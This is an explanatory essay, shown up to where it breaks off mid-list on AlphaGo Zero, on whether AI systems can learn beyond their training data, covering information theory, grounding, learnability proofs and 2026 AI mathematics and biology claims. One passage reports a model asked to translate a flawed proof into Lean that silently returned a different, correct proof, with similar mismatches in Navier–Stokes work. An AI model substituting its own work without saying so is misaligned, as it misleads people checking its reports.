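Shannon's measure of information ignores how much work it takes to figure things out. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can read them and immediately play well. Similarly, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and anyone who has the number has all the information needed to find them. With a little effort, they will get 83 and 97. If the product had 600 digits, they would still have all the information, but no known method would find the primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

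Mathematics is the extreme case. A theorem that follows from the axioms can't be false, so its truth has zero uncertainty in Shannon's theory, even if nobody has proved it. No text or model can then carry any information, in this sense, about whether it is true. The data-processing inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so it can't show that a model will never prove a new theorem.

Kolmogorov complexity gives a similar bound:

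K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here x is the training text, f is the training procedure and f(x) is the resulting model. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and c is a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language. The shortest description of the model can't be much longer than the shortest descriptions of the text and the training procedure combined, because anyone with both could rerun the training.

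This bound also ignores computing time. A file with the first billion digits of pi has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can print it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero, the chess program from which grandmasters learned new ideas, used no human games, and that the rules of chess and the training algorithm both have short descriptions. By Kolmogorov's measure, the trained network therefore contains little more than the rules and the algorithm. AlphaZero still beats every human, so a similar bound on language models can't by itself show that they will never outperform the people who wrote their training data.

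### What a learner with limited computing can extract

Finzi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and New York University propose a measure that does take computing into account. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

Suppose someone wants to send a friend a large collection of chess games in as few bits as possible. She could first send a program that predicts each move, and then whatever extra information the friend needs wherever the predictions are uncertain. A longer program might predict better and save on the second part. If the program has to run within a time limit T, the best choice minimises:

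length of program + expected length of the data, given the program

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program for predicting it. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to a learner with a given amount of computing. A string that repeats 01 forever scores low on both, because a tiny program predicts all of it. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because there is no pattern for a program to capture.

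By this measure, computing can create information. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and its two neighbours' values. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

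| Rule | What happened in training | Randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn to recognise them. The three rules are about equally short and were run for the same number of steps, but only Rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

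A model can also learn a method that the process behind its data never used. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. To predict the name that the detective announces on the last page, a model has to work out who did it. The author didn't have to solve the crime, because she could choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. (A model might also guess from the conventions of the genre, so a correct name doesn't prove that it followed the clues.)

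Finzi and colleagues built a cleaner version, in which a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the chances that one symbol follows another. The models saw each sequence along with only part of its table. The program just looked up the chances, but the models learned to estimate the missing ones from the symbols they had already seen. In a harder version with rule 30, the models had to infer hidden cells, and the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. So what a model can extract from its data depends heavily on how hard the inference is.

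The order of the data also matters, although it doesn't change the total Shannon information. The researchers trained models on records of online chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final position, so a model could get the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

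This work doesn't show that a model can learn just anything from a fixed text. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, and Finzi and colleagues warn that the structure may be useless for a given task. They also have to estimate epiplexity, because nobody can search through every possible program. Their two methods often give estimates that differ by a factor of several, though they tend to rank datasets in a similar order. In their extrapolations from existing training results, epiplexity levels off for a dataset of fixed size even as computing power grows without limit. The sceptics are therefore right that a model can learn only a limited amount from a fixed text, but that amount can be far more than the text's authors knew.

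### When new observations arrive

All of this assumes that the system only ever has its training text. If it also gets an observation, such as a thermometer reading from a greenhouse, the limit rises:

I(world; text and observation) = I(world; text) + I(world; observation | text)

The last term is the information the reading adds for someone who already has the text. It is zero if the text already gave the temperature, and large if the greenhouse could have been at any temperature from freezing to 40 degrees. A model with a web search tool or a laboratory instrument gets observations like this, and so does one that learns from the scores of its own attempts. The theorem still applies, but the limit is now the information in everything the system has received, including the observations. How much systems actually learn this way is a separate, empirical question.

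By contrast, a tool that only calculates gives a model no new information about the greenhouse, although it may help the model work out what the reading implies.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) make a different version of the objection in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means, no matter how much of it there is. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, the relation between those marks and what people use them to communicate. Understanding a sentence takes more than knowing which sentences usually follow it, because a listener has to work out what the speaker was trying to communicate, and that usually concerns something outside language.

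They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and doesn't know any English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

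The octopus manages small talk well. When A describes how to build a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can respond acceptably with a vague compliment, although it has no idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails here because it would have to connect the words to actual sticks and bears. When they put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

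The octopus faces the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary, because each definition leads only to more words she doesn't know. For her to learn the language, some of the words have to connect to something other than words.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children. One study noted in passing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. In another, babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after short sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. This suggests that children need interaction to learn a language, but it is weaker evidence about a machine trained on far more words than any child could hear.

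The argument is strongest for words like "coconut". Someone could learn from text alone that coconuts are brown, grow on palms and contain a sweet liquid. But if she had never connected any word to anything she could see or touch, she couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. The argument is weaker for words whose meaning consists mostly of relations to other words. Someone who learned from text how to add, multiply and compare numbers would understand most of what "seven" means. Colour words are somewhere in between, since she could learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow, but not what orange looks like.

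Bender and Koller's own example of computer code shows how hard it is to keep meaning out of a text. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but not on the programs' outputs. They admit it is unfair to expect such a model to predict what a new program would do, but only because they think the code lacks the necessary information. They acknowledge that shared code often includes tests that list the correct output for a given input, but reply that the model's developers would have to build in the ability to interpret these tests. This seems doubtful, because a model that has to predict the number at the end of a test will do better if it works out what the program does, and nobody has to label the line as a test.

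In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) mentions another reply he has made elsewhere. He thinks the history of physics is relevant to whether a learner with suitable starting assumptions could learn to predict physical events.

Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems that learn only by predicting text. They accept that a system could learn meaning, at least in part, from text combined with photographs or from records of how people respond to each other. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and developers adjust them using people's ratings. The argument therefore doesn't directly apply to these models, so a good answer from one of them about the bear wouldn't refute it.

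A stricter critic could say that images don't help either. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle argued that connecting the room to a camera would just give the man more symbols he didn't understand. But this objection, like Feser's, would also apply to people, whose brains receive only electrical pulses from the eyes. Reference seems to depend on whether the signals vary with the things referred to and whether the system can use them to tell one thing from another. Captioned photographs can teach a model to pick out a coconut. Video can also show how coconuts fall and roll, and a robot can learn what happens when it pushes one.

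### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The arguments so far concern information missing from the data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that even if a machine had perfect data, learning from them would take too much computing. They claim to have proved that no feasible method can create human-like intelligence by learning from human behaviour.

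They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning that exists now or ever will. She is also guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies:

P(A(s) is one of the behaviours in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

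Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in that situation. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do a little better. The required margin is ε(n), where n is the maximum length of a situation's description. The margin can shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as her chance of doing so isn't negligible.

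The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must work out whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Most experts think that no such methods exist.

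Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast way to learn human-like behaviour. van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run her learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

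This would solve a puzzle that supposedly has no fast solution, so they conclude that Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

The result is in one way more serious than the no-free-lunch theorem, where most of the rules have no pattern to learn, because here the learner knows that a good program exists and still can't find it quickly. In encryption, for example, the key may be short, but a spy with thousands of encrypted messages can't work it out.

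But the first step of the proof has a serious gap, as Guerzhoy points out. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, while the examples in the puzzle can come from almost any process that a computer can simulate quickly, so her method isn't guaranteed to work on them. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both kinds of data, which hides the change. They prove only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this very broad kind, which computer scientists already knew.

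Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and points out that the mathematics stays the same. If the proof worked, it would therefore also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label these photographs, which machines have done well since 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The theorem's standard for success is very low. This is supposed to make the theorem more impressive, but it also makes the conclusion easier to check. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word a person wrote far more accurately than chance, even after thousands of words of context. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that predicting words is only a small part of what people do, though they also apply their conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning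 and perception.

They could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost as varied as the data in the puzzle, since people can think about nearly anything. Guerzhoy replies that behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. Some human behaviour can't be learned from examples, such as encrypting messages with a secret random key, but failing to predict those messages wouldn't make a machine any less intelligent. A working proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that no learner could start with assumptions that suit this behaviour, the way the first networks to do well on ImageNet started with assumptions that suit photographs.

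Guerzhoy doesn't claim to prove that such learning is feasible. Human behaviour could still be too hard to learn from examples, but this proof doesn't show that it is.

### Which limits are real, and do people share them?

The slogan about training data covers several claims, and only the first in this table is a theorem.

| Claim | Status | Does it apply to people? |
|---|---|---|
| A system can't contain more information about the world than it has received | Theorem | Yes, if what they receive includes their genes and everything they sense |
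| A system can't work out anything that the authors of its data didn't know | False | No; Le Verrier and Swanson are counterexamples |
| A system that has only text can't connect words to objects | Plausible for "coconut", weak for "seven" | Yes, for someone with only a Chinese dictionary |
| No feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples | Unproven | Children do learn it, though with brains like those of the people they copy |
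| Current training methods will get little out of text beyond what its authors knew | Empirical conjecture | Depends on the person |

Sceptics need the last claim to predict what language models will do, and only tests on new problems can settle whether it is true. It could be true even though the second is false, because a text can imply a fact that is too hard for a particular system to extract.

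A historian locked in a library with only the model's training text would face the same limit as the model. The same is true of other formal limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results like Gödel's to language models, acknowledges that the same limits apply to human reasoning if it works like a finite formal system. The historian has an advantage only if she can leave the library. She can then visit the places she has read about, question people who disagree with the books and remember their answers the next year, whereas a released model usually keeps the parameters it had when training ended.

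## What have models found that was not in their training data?

In 2026, language models settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. The answers can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. A sceptic can still argue that the models only rearranged ideas from human papers. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as new.

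### Degrees of novelty

Something can be new in at least four senses:

- It can be a new instance of a known pattern. Anyone who has learned long addition can add two 30-digit numbers that nobody has added before.
- It can be a new combination of known ideas, like Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.
- It can be a result new to everyone, which answers a question that people had asked and couldn't answer. Le Verrier's position for Neptune was one.
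- It can be a new framework of concepts. Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, but Newton explained them with a force that also makes apples fall.

An answer can be new even if the ideas behind it are old. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using laws that Newton had published about 160 years earlier. Similarly, a model that solves an open problem has found an answer that wasn't in its training text, but it may have used only methods that mathematicians already had.

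### Playing better than the teachers

A model can outperform everyone it learned from without having a new idea. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games from Lichess, an online chess site, leaving out all games by players rated above a certain limit. The limit was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (A player rated 400 above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the points available in their games.) The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

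Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced levels. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't get past its limit.

These results depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than its favourite option. If the model gives move i a probability of pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability:

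pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose that in some position half the players in the data find the strong move, 30 per cent make one blunder and 20 per cent make another. A model that has learned these proportions will play as follows:

| Temperature | Strong move | First blunder | Second blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the model blunders as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, the model's average result at this temperature is the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

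Voting can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose 11 judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

A majority of the 11 judges would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 judges about 98 per cent of the time. But voting also magnifies shared mistakes. If each of the 11 judges were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

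Weak chess players mostly blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position but by more than 5 in a few, and those few probably decided many of the games. Zhang and colleagues suspect the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. In common positions, the players in its data chose more similar moves. Players rated 1000 are a bit like players rated 1500 who make random mistakes, but players rated 1500 also have blind spots that most of them share.

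A vote can't produce a good move that nearly everyone overlooks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. AlphaZero surpassed the experts by learning from games against itself instead of from human games.

### Erdős problems under controlled conditions

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because there are no correct answers to vote for. Their proofs can also be checked unusually strictly with the proof assistant Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language.

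The first big claim was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. The search was helpful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

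Later claims were better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial transformation can be undone, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. One AI solution combined ideas in a new way, using a branch of mathematics that, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

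A list of successes can still mislead. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. When OpenAI announced ten results by GPT-6 Astra in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI didn't say how many.

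*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports every failure as well as the successes. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions he considered worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet. Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

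Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it eventually solved 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five was a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, and the goal is to find how small the largest number can be. Powers of two work, so with four numbers you can use 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction people had found got it down to about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

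Another of Astra's solutions went against what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points always differ. They thought the whole network might need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece could be coloured with two after deleting a few links. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number of deleted links grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

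Bloom picked the problems and people wrote or checked the formal statements, but nobody guided the model during an attempt. It is harder to say how new the ideas are. Astra disproved the colouring conjecture in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that it used three distinct arguments, which makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing a single forgotten paper. But they warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from an old one presented differently. The disproof of the 1931 conjecture used linear algebra, and Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

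In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the release included solutions to many of the paper's 68 problems at once, and people and machines together had solved 17 by 29 October. None of the models Epoch tested had a published knowledge cut-off later than June, when all of these problems were still unsolved, so the models could not have learned the solutions in training.

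### The Navier–Stokes claim

The most famous of OpenAI's 2026 results concerns the equations of fluid flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force, such as a spoon stirring it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that a smooth flow never blows up without an outside force. The other two say that a flow can blow up, and the prover may choose a smooth force to show this.

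On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof by an unreleased model. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem: for every viscosity, some smooth force drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1 while the fluid's energy stays bounded. This proves the two statements of the prize problem that allow a force and leaves the unforced case open. Scientific American reports that the proof solves the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined the problem without a force, and some may call the result a loophole.

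People did more here than in the Erdős test, though it is unclear how much more. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI started the run after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and had the model work on all six that remained. Up to 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that separate groups of agents worked on the four Clay statements, and that OpenAI's papers don't describe how the system found its proofs.

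Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years constructing flows that blow up under a force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on their work and spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which came from this work, gives an unusually open account of who did what. The authors had the ideas for adapting the older proof, and the models did the delicate bookkeeping and much of the writing. Claude's first version was too complicated, so the authors simplified it with ideas of their own.

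Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before it was public, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. If the model did learn from them, it may have had a hint that no published paper contained. But the sessions can't have contained the whole answer unless the pair had already proved the Navier–Stokes result.

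### What outsiders have checked

Lean can certify a theorem without certifying the written proof that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this with a school-level example. Astra was given a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra was supposed to translate this proof into Lean, but it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original proof was sound.

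Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper needs control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker statement. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

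Mathematicians outside OpenAI have also worked on a written proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs a flow that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) uses rapid pulses to correct the remaining error. Both cite OpenAI's manuscript, so they don't show that people would have found the result without it.

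The theorem is new whichever proof is better, so the mismatch doesn't support the claim that a model can't go beyond its training data. But the mismatch does make it harder to tell how much of the reasoning is new.

OpenAI's next result shows more clearly where the ideas came from. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is half of another Clay problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

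The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." On his account, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work on a plan that a person had already laid out. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such plan, and Witten guesses that a solution is a long way off, so a proof by a machine would be much better evidence of new ideas.

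On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in those parts. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was right.

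Reports differ on how much outsiders had checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof, while the newspaper's later article says nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true, because running the code and comparing its statement with the original problem are separate checks. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations without any force, which would close the supposed loophole. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

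### A disputed enzyme

Credit is even harder to assign in biology, where no program can certify a discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, involving a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

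Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had found this pattern more than a year earlier. They hadn't published it, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had used Claude regularly for three years and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

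NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only that the pattern beside it is new. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial direction and ran the laboratory experiments, and other people had collected the DNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

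If Mestre's account is right, his group found the pattern first. But if Claude never learned from his sessions, it still found something in the DNA that it hadn't read about. Anthropic could test whether a leak explains the result by giving the same search to an older model whose training ended before Mestre first shared the pattern. If the older model noticed the pattern too, a leak couldn't be the explanation. If it didn't, that would prove little, because the older model might be less capable.

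### Orbits without gravity

Other experiments show that a model can predict its data almost perfectly and still miss the idea that explains them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets and asked whether it would get from Kepler to Newton. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

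The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately. To find out whether it had also learned the law that governs them, the researchers gave it a little information about the forces and looked at how it extrapolated to other cases. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions, but the resulting formula was nonsense. In general, models that did better on this kind of probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the same rules.

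The data contained enough information to find Newton's law, since Newton worked it out largely from the kind of regularities in the planets' paths that Kepler had described. The model probably missed the law because its training only rewarded predicting the next position correctly, which a model can do by continuing a curve without any notion of force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even when the training set reached 20 billion tokens, or pieces of data. The paper looks for the cause in the model's inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation to another.

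The model was about the size of GPT-2, tiny by 2026 standards. But researchers can't simply repeat the experiment with Astra, because its training text is full of Newton's law. For a fair test of a large model, they would have to remove the law and everything that depends on it from the training data, as in the proposal to test whether a model could rediscover relativity.

### Reasoning outside the training distribution

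Small models can also fail at tasks much easier than inventing physics. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They suspected that models were imitating the form of the reasoning in their training data. A commercial model's training data is too large for anyone to know what it leaves out, so they trained their own models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. They then changed the task, length and format of the test questions.

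For example, a model might have learned to move each letter of a word one place along the alphabet, so that CAT becomes DBU. A new task might be to reverse the word as well. A change of length might be a seven-letter word when every word in training had three letters, and a change of format might be the same question in different wording. A child who understood the rule could probably cope with the longer word. Zhao and colleagues found that their models' reasoning was "a brittle mirage" on questions outside the training distribution.

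This is good evidence that fluent steps don't prove a model has learned the rule, but it is weaker evidence about large models. If a model is trained on only one family of puzzles, little in its training data shows that the length of a word is unimportant, whereas a large model is trained on thousands of kinds of task in many lengths and formats. Astra's results on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to explain if every large model failed whenever a task was new.

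Astra solved Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, but its proofs don't show that it can reason well about a kind of problem it has never seen. A proof can be new as a whole even if every step in it is of a familiar kind. Astra could also run Lean during its attempts, see where an argument failed and try something else.

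## What can a system learn by acting and seeing the result?

When a model runs the proof checker Lean on a proof it has just written, it gets a result that no training text contains. A robot that pushes a cup gets the same kind of information when the cup tips over. Some researchers expect AI systems to learn more from the results of their own actions than they learned from human writing.

### The argument from experience

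Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, defines experience as "the data you get when you interact with the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He illustrates this with a video of a baby crawling around and examining his toys, and says that language models still can't generate new knowledge in this way. He makes the full case with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue roughly as follows:

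1. A system that imitates people can become competent at many things, but probably not superhuman at most of them.
2. Developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs aren't in that data.
4. A system that acts produces new data, and the data get better as the system does.
5. The results of its actions can also expose mistakes that it picked up from people.
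6. So most future progress will come from experience.

The essay gives no figures for the second step. The third step is too strong, because a text can imply things nobody has noticed, as Swanson found with fish oil. But the fourth and fifth steps would hold even if human writing never ran out.

Silver and Sutton support the fifth by imagining a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. It might have explained physical events by spirits, and more reading from the same period would only have confirmed this, while an experiment could have contradicted it.

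A system that can act can also learn some things that it couldn't learn by watching. Someone who watches a barometer will notice that the needle falls before storms. If she pushes the needle down herself and no storm comes, she learns that the needle doesn't cause the weather. A model can read about people's experiments, but only the ones they thought of running and wrote down.

Silver and Sutton add that the source of the score matters. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will taste good is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and says it was dry is reporting a result, which Silver and Sutton call a "grounded" reward. They think a system that learns only from advance judgements can't find strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. In 2016, for example, several commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a mistake.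 AlphaGo won, but a human judge who scored each move might have trained it never to play that one.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

The clearest example of learning from experience is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with the rules of Go and no human games, and it learned by repeating four steps:

1. **Act.** A neural network looks at the board, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these numbers to explore about 1,600 continuations, and the program chooses a move that the search favours.
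2. **Observe.** The program sees the new position and then plays the other side, until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules determine the winner.
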